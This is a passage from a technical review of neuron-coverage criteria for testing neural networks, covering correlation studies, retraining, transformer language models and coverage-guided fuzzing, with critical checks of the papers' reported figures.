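They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether the network with higher coverage in each pair is also the more robust one. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs where this is true minus the share where it is false. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, it was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is the less robust one in about 65% of pairs.

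The results for the range-based criteria depended on the dataset. On MNIST, none of the three correlated significantly with robustness. On CIFAR-10, KMNC correlated negatively with the CLEVER score and SNAC correlated positively, although SNAC's correlation was below the 0.4 that Dong and colleagues require for a moderate correlation. The results also varied by network type, and the GoogLeNet models often showed the opposite pattern from the others.

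If the same images reach more sections in network A than in network B, A's activation values are more evenly spread over their ranges. There is no obvious reason why that should make A harder to fool, and nobody had repaired either network on the basis of the tests. The study is therefore a good argument against treating a high coverage percentage as a guarantee of robustness. But testers usually want to know which of two suites will find more errors in the same network, and the study doesn't answer that question.

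The study also found that KMNC correlated positively with neuron coverage, while NBC and SNAC had a medium or high correlation with each other but no positive correlation with the other criteria. Negative results about neuron coverage, such as those of Harel-Canada and colleagues, may therefore be more likely to apply to KMNC than to NBC and SNAC, although a correlation across networks might not hold across test suites.

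### Retraining on high-coverage tests

When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, a programmer can fix it. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is retraining it with the inputs it got wrong. Coverage would be useful here if tests that added more coverage also led to larger improvements.

Among their 75 retrained networks, Dong and colleagues found no correlation between the change in robustness and the KMNC, NBC or SNAC coverage that the adversarial examples had added to the original test suite.

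| Comparison | KMNC | NBC | SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacked or misclassified inputs, equal-size suites (Chen, Yan and colleagues) | No moderate correlation in general | No moderate correlation in general | The same, but best of five criteria |
| CLEVER score, MNIST networks (Dong and colleagues) | None | None | None |
| CLEVER score, CIFAR-10 networks (Dong and colleagues) | Negative | None reported | Weak positive |
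| Gain in robustness after retraining (Dong and colleagues) | None | None | None |

The retraining result has a weakness that favours neither side. Dong and colleagues kept only the attacks that succeeded, and average success ranged from 25% for JSMA on the VGG digit networks to 94% for FGSM on the LeNets. Some suites therefore grew much more than others, so the coverage gains partly reflect the number of added images. Adversarial examples that still fooled the network after the researchers added more noise raised KMNC, NBC and SNAC more than the others did. This fits the earlier finding that CW, which makes very small changes, has the least effect on the boundary criteria.

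In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained eight networks, across three datasets, on tests generated by several coverage-guided tools and by the CW and PGD attacks. They then measured the networks' accuracy under attack. Raising the coverage of the training data did not consistently improve the networks. Those retrained on coverage-guided tests resisted the kinds of change in those tests, such as blurring, but remained vulnerable to PGD. Networks retrained on PGD examples resisted PGD but remained vulnerable to the changes used in the coverage-guided tests.

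Whether retraining improves a network depends on which errors one counts. The resistance to blurring may also have little to do with coverage, since a network trained on blurred images will probably make fewer errors on blurred images however the training images were chosen. To show that coverage helped, one would have to retrain a second copy on the same number of blurred images chosen without regard to coverage, then compare the two.

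Yan and colleagues suggest why the analogy with bug fixing fails. Executing a new statement in a program is a discrete event that usually exercises some new function. A network's behaviour is continuous, and its meaning may lie in the pattern of values across a whole layer, so activating one more neuron need not correspond to anything new. Dong and colleagues add that a programmer's repair leaves the rest of the program unchanged, while retraining can change weights throughout the network, in effect producing a new model to which the coverage that justified the retraining no longer applies.

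The coverage-guided tools also usually changed images more than CW and PGD did, often visibly. Yan and colleagues compare testing with such images to calling a program with inputs that violate its preconditions. The network's users may never encounter the errors these images cause.

A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), added a larger network and higher-resolution images. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based attacks, both at finding errors and at making networks more robust. It also confirmed that retraining on gradient-based examples does not repair the errors that coverage-driven tests expose. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to non-differentiable image changes, which gradient-based attacks can't make. But when the replication restricted the coverage-driven tools to differentiable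 changes, retraining on gradient-based examples still did not repair the errors.

This is the most favourable result for coverage-guided testing in the retraining studies. A team that trains only against PGD will leave errors in its network that a coverage-guided tool can find. KMNC, NBC or SNAC may not be why the tool finds them, because the tools also differ from the attacks in how they alter images and search for errors.

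### Adversarial examples as a yardstick

Most of these studies treat adversarial examples as errors and measure how coverage responds to them. Kim and colleagues argue that this confuses coverage with the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a large suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a suite of only edge cases may produce many errors and leave most of a network's normal behaviour untested. A criterion that gives such a suite a low score may be working correctly. If so, researchers who rank criteria by how high they score adversarial suites may be judging them by the wrong property.

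The three-neuron layer from the worked example illustrates this for each criterion. Suppose the network classifies x1, x2 and x3 correctly but misclassifies x4.

| Suite | Errors | KMNC, k = 5 | NBC | SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 | 0 of 3 | 8/15 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 alone | 0 of 1 | 3/15 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 alone | 1 of 1 | 1/15 | 2/6 | 1/3 |

The faulty input, x4, takes two neurons out of their normal ranges, so KMNC ranks it last, even against a single correct input, and NBC and SNAC rank it first. Kim and colleagues' argument is about coverage in general, but it applies best to KMNC. Ma and colleagues designed NBC and SNAC to register unusual activity, so it's fairer to expect those two to respond to a suite of edge cases.

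The argument also applies less well when a researcher adds adversarial examples to an ordinary test suite, as Ma and colleagues did. The suite still contains the ordinary inputs, so it covers normal behaviour as well as edge cases.

Kim and colleagues also make the practical objection that ordinary inputs near the boundary between two classes can cause errors that no attack would generate. For many systems, handling these inputs correctly is at least as important as withstanding an attacker. A criterion that performed well on adversarial examples alone might be a poor guide to these errors.

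Researchers who use adversarial examples can reply that coverage matters because of errors. Kim and colleagues themselves say that the ultimate goal of a coverage criterion is to make a test set strong enough to detect all or most faults. A criterion that shows no relation to any set of known errors isn't useful to a tester, even if it measures something else. Ma and colleagues, who invented the criteria, relied on adversarial examples to promote them, so it is also reasonable to judge the criteria by that standard. Chen, Yan and colleagues strengthen this reply, because they also counted errors on ordinary inputs and the structural criteria still did poorly in general.

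A network with 99% accuracy makes about one error on 100 ordinary images, so suites of that size differ little in their number of natural errors, and a correlation with coverage would be hard to detect. Most of the errors in the equal-size suites must have come from the attacks. On balance, the negative results count against the claim, suggested by DeepGauge's experiments, that higher coverage means more adversarial errors. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of error.

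Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of fault. They used a tool called DeepCrime to create 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, each with a deliberate fault of the sort developers introduce by mistake. A test suite "kills" a mutant if its results expose the fault. The ordinary test images killed 44 mutants, and harmlessly altered images of the kind Yuan and colleagues had treated as weak killed 46. Kim and colleagues explain that such alterations push images closer to the boundaries between classes, where a mutant is more likely to give a different answer.

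A difference of two mutants out of 101 is enough to contradict a rule that ordinary images are always the stronger suite, but too small to show that altered images are better. The comparison also differs slightly from that of Yuan and colleagues, who altered 1,000 images and compared them with 10,000, whereas Kim and colleagues describe altering the original test set. This check covered only the number of mutants killed, so it can't show whether KMNC, NBC or SNAC would have predicted which suite killed more.

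For future comparisons, Kim and colleagues recommend using real faults or, because no comprehensive collection of those exists yet, artificial ones like these mutants. They also suggest building a sequence of test suites, each containing all the tests in the previous one. Researchers then know that each suite is at least as strong as the one before without assuming that one kind of image is more diverse than another, and they can measure how much a monotonic criterion rises at each step. But the suites also grow at each step, so such an experiment would still need a second sequence that grows by the same number of randomly chosen ordinary tests.

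## The criteria on transformer language models

Most of the evidence on these criteria comes from image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues list generality across tasks and models as an open problem in coverage-guided testing. Ren and colleagues applied KMNC, NBC, SNAC and neuron coverage to language models, along with newer criteria that measure neurons together. Their findings on errors were mostly negative. One of the study's authors, Lei Ma, was also the first author of *DeepGauge*, which introduced KMNC, NBC and SNAC.

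All the models in the study are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, where several heads work in parallel to mix information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once. GPT-2 and Llama-2 are decoder-only models, which produce text one token at a time, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder.

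The researchers fine-tuned the models to classify news, rate film reviews, judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also used translation and summarisation tasks.

### Which outputs count as neurons

Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each layer. They do not report totals, so the following totals are based on the usual sizes of these models.

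| Outputs that count as neurons | BERT | Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, joined together | 768 | 4,096 |
| The same after the block's final weights | 768 | 4,096 |
| Middle of the feed-forward block | 3,072 | 11,008 |
| End of the feed-forward block | 768 | 4,096 |
| Total per layer | 5,376 | 23,296 |
| Total over all layers | 64,512 (12 layers) | 745,472 (32 layers) |

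They leave out the queries, keys and values from which each head computes its output, because they regard these as steps in the attention calculation rather than separate units. They later suggest that future criteria should include the queries, keys and values, which may carry more information about errors.

### Averaging over tokens

Each neuron in a transformer has one value per token, but the criteria need one value per text. Ren and colleagues therefore average each neuron's values over all input tokens. They treat tokens like the positions in a feature map, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token.

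As with feature maps, the average can hide a strong response at one position. A model may give the wrong output because of one "not" in a text, while the average for the neuron that responds to that word barely moves within its range.

Text length also affects the bounds. If token values were independent, the average over 10 tokens would vary about three times as much as the average over 100. Many of the highest and lowest values therefore probably come from short texts, and a tester could raise NBC just by adding very short texts. Ren and colleagues don't say whether they exclude padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to a common length. For three of the four classification tasks, texts average 20 to 40 words and the maximum length is 128 tokens, so padding, if included, could make up most of the average.

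Keeping the tokens separate greatly increases the number of neurons to cover. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adapts k-multisection coverage to BERT with a separate neuron for each position in the text and for each pair of positions in each attention head. For texts of up to 128 tokens, this gives about 1.3 million neurons for positions and 2.4 million for pairs. Moving a sentence one word to the right can also reach new sections even if the model treats it the same way. To reduce the number of neurons, Sekhon and colleagues count only words and word pairs that matter for the model's predictions.

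### The size of the profiling set

Ren and colleagues take the bounds from training data but do not state how many texts they used. They mention sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 when discussing future work, but do not connect either number to profiling.

The researchers probably profiled on about 5,000 texts, judging by the formula for chance, m / (n + m). With 5,000 test texts, the expected SNAC is 83.3% for 1,000 profiling texts, 50% for 5,000, and between 16.7% and 0.9% for the full training sets of the classification tasks, which have 25,000 to 550,000 texts. The ordinary test texts reached 45.1% on Llama-2, 49.9% on BERT and 49.8% on T5. A difference between training and test texts could also raise SNAC, but it would have to be large and produce nearly the same result in all three models.

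If the estimate is right, the normal ranges are too narrow for the corner-case label to do much to separate unusual texts from ordinary ones. An ordinary text would take Llama-2 into about 2 × 745,472 / 5,001 ≈ 298 corner-case regions by chance, so practically every text would be a corner case under *DeepGauge*'s definition.

The lower regions are also much easier to reach than in the image models. Llama-2's NBC on the ordinary texts is 45.0%, which implies a lower-region coverage of 2 × 45.0 − 45.1 = 44.9%. Attention outputs can be negative, and an average over many tokens is rarely exactly zero, so few neurons have a fixed minimum that makes the lower region unreachable.

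### Wrong answers compared with harmless changes

For their main experiment, Ren and colleagues built a control that *DeepGauge* lacked:

1. Take 5,000 test texts that the model classifies correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Make a "noise" copy of each by changing characters or words in a way that leaves the prediction the same.
3. Make an adversarial copy of each that changes the prediction. The researchers used DeepWordBug, which alters characters, TextFooler, which replaces words, and TextBugger, which does both.
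4. Measure the coverage of the originals alone, of the originals plus the noise copies, and of the originals plus the adversarial copies.

In the paper's example, the model predicts whether two questions are equivalent. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" leaves the prediction unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reverses it.

The table gives the gain in coverage over the original texts, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for noise and the second for adversarial copies.

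| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |

Adversarial texts raise SNAC by more than 20 points, but harmless noise raises it nearly as much, so the adversarial results alone would overstate how strongly SNAC responds to errors. In the decoder-only models, noise raises SNAC 96% as much as the adversarial texts do, and KMNC 90% as much. In the encoder-decoder models, noise raises NBC more than the adversarial texts do.

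Neuron coverage shows the largest separation between adversarial texts and noise, although *DeepGauge* criticised it as too coarse to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. In the decoder-only models, adversarial texts increase it more than twice as much as noise does. This is only one result, though, and in the other two architectures the difference is 0.2 points.

Even the small remaining differences may have little to do with errors. An attack keeps altering a text until the prediction changes, so the adversarial copies may contain more changes than the noise copies. Ren and colleagues describe the two kinds of change as similar but do not report matching the number of altered words.

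The harmless noise copies raise SNAC by a surprisingly large 19.4 to 21.8 points. If the researchers profiled on 5,000 texts, adding 5,000 fresh ordinary texts should raise it by only 16.7 points, from 50% to 66.7%, and a near-copy should add less than a fresh text. Perhaps a misspelling breaks a familiar word into pieces the model seldom saw in training. SNAC would then rise with odd spelling, whether or not the spelling causes an error.

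The paper reports the advantage of adversarial texts over noise as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results. Neither figure matches its table of gains, where the average difference is 0.23 percentage points across all 33 pairs of entries, including those for the newer criteria, and 0.21 points for KMNC, NBC and SNAC alone. All these figures support the same conclusion, but the second decimal doesn't deserve much weight.

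### What the significance tests add

Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples and ran paired t-tests. A paired t-test takes the difference between the adversarial and noise gains in each run, then compares the average difference with how much the differences vary between runs. If the five differences were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points, the average would be only 0.4 points, but all five would have the same sign and the p-value would be about 0.002. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference.

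Eleven of the twelve comparisons in the table above have p-values below 0.05. For the decoder-only models, the p-values are 0.005 for KMNC, 0.020 for NBC, 0.019 for SNAC and 0.002 for neuron coverage. The adversarial texts therefore seem to raise coverage slightly more than noise does. But a tester needs the difference to be large enough to recognise a suite with more errors. Even a reliable difference of half a point is useless if replacing some ordinary texts with others changes coverage by more than that.

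The tests may also overstate the evidence, because five subsamples from the same pool of texts can overlap, and overlapping samples vary less than independent ones.

One p-value doesn't match the averages. For the encoder-decoder models, the paper reports p = 0.064 for the hypothesis that adversarial texts increase NBC more than noise does, but noise increased it more on average. A one-sided test of that hypothesis should give a p-value above 0.5, so either the test was two-sided or one of the entries is wrong.

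### Variety and class balance

The criteria did much better as measures of variety. Ren and colleagues compared three test suites: 5,000 different texts, a suite of the same size made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts, and a larger suite made the same way from the same small set. (The paper gives the number of starting texts as 100 in one place and in another as a tenth of the original suite, which would be 500.) They expected the varied suite to have the highest coverage and the smaller suite of altered copies the lowest.

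| Llama-2, classification | 5,000 different texts | Larger suite of copies | 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 100 | 87.5% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| NBC | 45.0% | 36.2% | 26.3% |
| SNAC | 45.1% | 36.4% | 26.5% |

Across classification and generation tasks, NBC and SNAC gave the expected order in all ten cases, KMNC in 14 of 15, and neuron coverage in 11 of 15. The tables show 44 successes in 55 cases for all criteria together, but the paper's text gives 44 of 56.

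The difference between the two suites of copies is weak evidence, since a monotonic criterion tends to rise with suite size. The varied suite scores higher than the larger suite of copies, which is stronger evidence because here variety raised the score more than size did. This holds in every case for KMNC, NBC and SNAC, including the one where KMNC ranked the two suites of copies in the wrong order.

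This differs from the film-review experiment of Yuan and colleagues, where shuffled copies of 100 reviews added more KMNC than real reviews did at k = 100. They used a recurrent network and counted only the coverage added beyond the training data, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Kim and colleagues' objection still applies, since the model may process altered copies as new inputs. But Ren and colleagues' results suggest that copies of a few texts are a poor substitute for different texts when the aim is to cover a wide range of neuron values.

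To test the effect of class balance, the researchers compared a suite of 5,000 texts from one class with a suite of 5,000 split equally between two classes. The model classifies every text in both suites correctly.

| Criterion | Llama-2: one class → two | BERT: one class → two | T5: one class → two |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 100 | 82.3 → 87.5% | 84.0 → 93.0% | 79.4 → 87.3% |
| NBC | 32.7 → 45.0% | 42.0 → 49.6% | 35.0 → 49.1% |
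| SNAC | 32.7 → 45.1% | 42.4 → 49.8% | 36.6 → 49.8% |

Coverage rises in all nine comparisons, and suite size can't explain it. A likely reason is that some neurons respond more strongly to one class than another, so texts from one class rarely exceed the highest value recorded for the other class during profiling.

Ren and colleagues count 30 successes in 33 cases across all criteria, but a success also requires 5,000 texts from one class to score higher than 2,500 from that class, which mostly tests the effect of size. The table also gives two KMNC values for 2,500 single-class texts on BERT that can't both be right, 75.1% at k = 50 and 77.5% at k = 100. Each section at k = 50 consists of two sections at k = 100, so the same suite can't score higher at k = 100.

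A tester could use these results to check whether a set of unlabelled texts is unbalanced across classes. If the labels are already known, counting the texts in each class takes much less work.

### Searching for errors with coverage as a guide

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they created new tests. They started from 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing the tense or repeating words. If an altered text changed the model's prediction, the program recorded it as adversarial. If the prediction stayed the same but coverage rose, the program queued the text for further alteration. Each strategy produced 10,000 texts.

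| Guide | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper gives the improvement from the combined guide as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. The table supports a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which means about 29% more adversarial texts than random alteration produced. The researchers did not try KMNC as a guide.

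On translation and summarisation, BLEU (a score for how closely the output matches a reference text) fell by 7.11% with random alteration, by 7.56% to 7.94% with a single criterion and by 10.65% with all three.

These gains are larger than the tiny differences between noise and adversarial texts would suggest. Ren and colleagues explain that a weak signal accumulates when a search uses it repeatedly. Another possible explanation is that texts in the queue are altered several times, so the guided search may reach texts further from the originals. More heavily altered texts are more likely to change a prediction, whatever their coverage. A fair control would put the same number of randomly chosen altered texts back in the queue.

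The comparison also holds the number of texts constant rather than the running time. The combined guide took about 265 seconds for classification and 7,702 seconds, or more than two hours, for generation. Random alteration could have produced many more texts in that time.

### Following the model step by step

In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) object that neuron coverage and NBC ignore how a language model's activity changes while it generates an answer. Their own criteria take every generation step into account. One counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold at any step, and another requires this at more than a set number of steps. They also adapt k-multisection coverage to attention heads. A head outputs many numbers at each step, so they reduce these to a single statistic, such as the mean or variance, and divide its range into k sections.

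This avoids losing a head's brief response in an average over the whole text, but it makes coverage depend on answer length. A 200-token answer gives each head about 200 chances to reach a new section, while a one-word answer gives it one or two. Two suites with the same number of prompts may therefore not be comparable.

Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 test questions from 100 starting questions that covered one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, coverage based on the mean attention output rose from 8.0% with one category to 9.4% with all categories. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that coverage reflects variety. Xie and colleagues did not measure KMNC, NBC or SNAC on the same questions, so it is unclear whether following each step improves on the older criteria.

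They also ran a guided search and compared it with a version that decides at random which altered prompts to keep, a control missing from the later study. On one set of open questions, 60% of the random version's tests produced a defective answer from Llama-2, compared with 86% for the search guided by the any-step threshold. This large difference again comes from a simple threshold rather than from sections. But the alterations included deleting and swapping random words, which can change what a question means. Ren and colleagues rejected word swaps for that reason, since "I saw a man with a telescope" means something different when its two nouns are swapped. Some of the defective answers may therefore be responses to questions whose meaning had changed.

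*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies coverage using prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. *Less is Enough* (2026) replaces neurons with features extracted from a model's activity by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, but it aims to create varied data rather than to find errors.

### Old models and short texts

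By 2026 standards, the models in these experiments are old and small. BERT dates from 2018 and has 110 million parameters, T5 has 220 million, and the Llama-2 version tested has 7 billion. Ren and colleagues found similar results for all three and concluded that the criteria work equally well across this range of sizes. But the three models also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size and gives little basis for predicting how well the criteria would work on much larger models.

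The tasks are also limited. The researchers cut texts off at 128 or 256 tokens, and most of their results concern classification, where an error is a wrong label. A long conversation or a program that a model writes over many steps can go wrong in ways these tasks don't include. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the input, to future work.

Measuring coverage also takes more computation as models grow, because a tester must record values from every layer for every token. Ren and colleagues suggest tracking only some layers or tokens, but choosing them well is a hard search problem. A tester also needs access to the model's internal values, so the criteria cannot be applied to models available only through an online service.

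## Using the criteria to generate and select tests

Testers can use a coverage criterion to generate more tests from a few hundred labelled images, or to decide which of thousands of unlabelled images to label first when they have little time. The criterion only has to detect when an altered image makes the network do something new to guide generation, but it has to rank the images that the network gets wrong near the top to be useful for selection.

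### The fuzzing loop in DeepHunter

Fuzzing means testing with large numbers of automatically altered inputs. Fuzzers for ordinary programs often keep an altered input for further changes if it executes code that earlier inputs did not. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DeepHunter*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their tool works as follows, as Xie, Chen and colleagues describe in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*:

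1. Profile the network on its training data.
2. Fill a queue with seeds, which are images that the network classifies correctly.
3. Pick an image from the queue, favouring those picked less often so far.
4. Alter it by changing its contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating it.
5. Run the altered image through the network. If the prediction differs from the one for the original, save the image as an error.
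6. If the prediction is the same, compute coverage. Add the image to the queue if it covers something that no queued image covers, and otherwise discard it.

Nobody has to label the new images, because the alterations are supposed to leave the label unchanged. The tool recognises errors in step 5, before it uses coverage in step 6, so coverage only determines which correctly classified images the tool will alter further.

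Suppose the queue holds only x1, which gives the values 1.0, 0.3 and 0.12 in the three-neuron layer. An altered copy gives 1.2, 0.45 and 0.14. With k = 5, the value of neuron b moves from section 3 to section 4, so a fuzzer guided by KMNC keeps the copy. All three values are inside their normal ranges, so a fuzzer guided by NBC or SNAC discards it. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 also discards it, because a is still the only neuron above the threshold.

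### How the criterion changes the search

The fuzzer keeps an image only if it switches on at least one new coverage flag, so the queue can grow by at most the number of flags that were off at the start. LeNet-4 has 148 neurons, so the queue can gain at most 148 images under neuron coverage or SNAC, 296 under NBC, and 148,000 under KMNC with k = 1,000.

Small changes to an image are usually enough to increase KMNC. Suppose each neuron had only a 1% chance of landing in an uncovered section, independently of the others. In a network with 148 neurons, an altered image would then reach at least one new section with probability 1 − 0.99^148, or 77%. With the 16,168 neurons of VGG-19, it would be practically certain to do so. The fuzzer then keeps nearly every altered image, much like a random search that puts every correctly classified copy back in the queue.

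Neuron coverage has the opposite problem. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images reached the same neuron coverage on LeNet-5 as the whole set, 84% at a threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0, a single image covered every neuron. A queue that starts with several hundred seeds therefore leaves few neurons uncovered, so the fuzzer soon discards almost every correctly classified copy.

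NBC and SNAC also accept few images. Most of their regions are uncovered at the start, but an image can reach one only by pushing a neuron's output outside the range seen in the profiling set. The search therefore favours alterations that produce extreme values, if any of the available alterations can.

A DeepHunter results page, *Time cost of seed selection*, is consistent with this difference between KMNC and neuron coverage. When KMNC guided the search, DeepHunter found more distinct errors as the number of initial seeds increased, whereas its error count tended to level off under neuron coverage.

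### Guided and random generation

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4 for 2,000 iterations, starting from 500 correctly classified test images. Each iteration took about 0.24 seconds, so a run took roughly eight minutes.

| Guide | Most images the queue can gain | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| None (random generation) | – | 390 |
| KMNC | 148,000 (if k = 1,000) | 1,124 |
| NBC | 296 | 1,743 |
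| SNAC | 148 | 1,858 |
| Most active neurons in each layer | 148 | 2,032 |
| Neuron coverage | 148 | 2,096 |

The paper shows the error counts as a bar chart. The four values between random generation and neuron coverage were read on the assumption that the bars follow the order of the legend.

Fuzzing guided by any of the five coverage criteria finds more errors than random generation. Of the five, neuron coverage, which *DeepGauge* had criticised as too coarse, finds the most errors and KMNC the fewest. A plausible reason for KMNC's result is that the fuzzer's queue fills with barely altered copies of inputs, so the fuzzer rarely returns to any one of them.

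The advantage over random generation is harder to explain. Under neuron coverage, the queue can gain at most 148 images, and probably gained far fewer, yet the guided run found about 1,700 more errors than the random one. Either a few extra starting images made a very large difference, or the two modes differ in some other way. The paper doesn't say whether random generation ever alters the same image twice. If it always starts from an original, the comparison may mainly show that several alterations fool a network more often than one does. As with the guided search for language models, a fair control would return randomly chosen altered images to the queue.

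The rule for picking images affected the number of errors found more than the choice of criterion did. With neuron coverage as the criterion, DeepHunter's rule found 2,096 errors and random selection from the queue found 2,030. Two rules that favour the newest images, taken from the earlier tools TensorFuzz and DeepTest, found 680 and 677. The count varied by a factor of about three between rules, compared with a factor of less than two between criteria.

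A much larger experiment points the same way. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, combined seven criteria with three picking rules on four image datasets, and ran each combination for 15,000 iterations. Their third rule, equalized sampling, stops altering copies of a seed once the fuzzer has done so 100 times. They counted how many of the original seeds led to at least one error:

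| Picking rule | Seeds that led to an error |
|---|---|
| TensorFuzz (favours the newest images) | 7.0% |
| DeepHunter (favours images picked less often) | 64.6% |
| Equalized sampling | 77.6% |

A raw error count doesn't show how many distinct causes the errors have. The campaigns on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, produced 923,289 misclassified images from 7,400 seeds, or about 125 per seed. Many of these are variations on the same picture and may have the same cause.

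The picking rule also affected retraining. On CIFAR-100, equalized sampling improved accuracy on unseen altered images by 84 percentage points, 60 more than TensorFuzz's rule. Networks retrained on the TensorFuzz images lost 43 points of accuracy on the ordinary test images. The differences between criteria were small by comparison, and Vekariya and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion alone has little effect. However, their experiment had no unguided run, so it is unclear whether any of the seven criteria helped.

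Running times differed far more than results. A campaign guided by KMNC took 52 hours on average, compared with about 19 hours for neuron coverage and just over two for the fastest criterion, which only measures how far an image's final-layer values lie from the average of its class. The researchers attribute KMNC's running time to checking each of 1,500 sections per neuron. The index formula for KMNC avoids these checks, so part of the running time is due to how the program computes KMNC.

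Guiding the search by KMNC didn't produce the highest KMNC. On CIFAR-100 it reached 75.8%, while guiding by the fastest criterion reached 79.8%. But the ranking of the guides may be unreliable. On every dataset, if one guide is left out, coverage under the neuron-based criteria almost never falls from one row of the results table to the next. This could be because the test suites happened to grow in that order, or because coverage flags were carried over from one suite to the next. The paper reports the number of misclassified images per dataset but not per guide, so readers can't tell whether either happened.

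### Whether the generated images are valid

A fuzzer reports an error whenever the prediction changes, on the assumption that the correct label has stayed the same. If a digit has become unreadable, or a rotated 6 now looks like a 9, the report is a false alarm. An image can also keep its correct label but look unlike anything the network's users would give it.

The loop increases both risks because it alters images that it has already altered. If each of fourteen steps cut the brightness by a tenth, the last image would have 23% of the original brightness. DeepHunter allows a shift, scaling, shear or rotation only once per image, because its developers found that repeating them tends to produce invalid images. It does allow repeated changes to pixel values. Other fuzzers also limit how many pixels may differ from the original seed, or by how much.

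*Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, a page by the tool's developers, shows a handwritten 3 that gradually acquires a ring of dots, shaped roughly like a rectangle or a zero, over fourteen steps until the network misreads it. The developers present this as an advantage of coverage guidance, since simple random changes would rarely produce such an image. But a digit-reading system would also rarely encounter such an image in ordinary use, so the example is better evidence of a weakness that an attacker might exploit than of a likely everyday failure.

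Xie and colleagues report that up to 98% of the images DeepHunter generates are valid, meaning that they keep the meaning of the original. Many of the reported errors could still be false alarms, because invalid images are more likely to change the prediction. Suppose a fuzzer generates 10,000 images, of which 200 are invalid. If the network misclassifies 5% of the valid images and changes its prediction on every invalid one, the fuzzer reports 490 real errors and 200 false alarms, so almost 30% of the reported errors are false. Testers therefore need to check validity among the images reported as errors as well as among all generated images.

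Vekariya and colleagues don't limit pixel changes, because fog, rain or a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel of a photograph without making it unrealistic. They use changes of this kind and supply a validity assessment with their data. In one of their examples, raising the contrast of a house number makes the network classify a 6 as a 5, although a person can still read the digit easily.

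NBC and SNAC need particular care because their coverage rises when neurons take values that never occurred on the training data, and unnatural images can easily produce such values. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage tended to make images look less natural. Aghababaeyan et al. (2023) later objected in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* that the artificial inputs used to validate coverage criteria are mostly unrealistic, and test a network's robustness instead of its accuracy.

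### Ranking an unlabelled pool by coverage

Selecting tests from a pool of real images avoids the problem of validity, but labelling the images takes a lot of work. Feng and colleagues note that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A useful ranking would let a tester label only the top-ranked images and still find most of the errors.

Testers of ordinary software rank tests by coverage in two ways:

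- Total coverage ranks each test by what it covers on its own.
- Additional coverage repeatedly picks the test that adds the most to what the tests already chosen cover. When no remaining test adds anything, total coverage decides the rest.

Ranking by total coverage only requires sorting the tests. Ranking by additional coverage takes much longer, because the tester has to recalculate how much each remaining test would add after every pick. In the worst case, the work grows with the number of objectives times the square of the number of tests. For LeNet-5 with 258 neurons (the count that Feng and colleagues use), k = 1,000 and 10,000 images, that is about 26 trillion checks.

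In the worked example, where x4 is the only error, ranking by total KMNC leaves x1, x2 and x3 tied and puts x4 last. With k = 5, ranking by additional coverage also puts x4 last, whichever of the others comes first. Ranking by NBC puts x4 first but leaves the other three tied, because they cover no corner-case region.

Nearly all tests tie under total KMNC on real images too, and the few in which a neuron's output falls outside its range rank last.

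### DeepGini's comparison

Feng and colleagues compared these rankings with DeepGini, which ignores the hidden neurons and uses only the network's output probabilities. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities for the N classes, the score of an image is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

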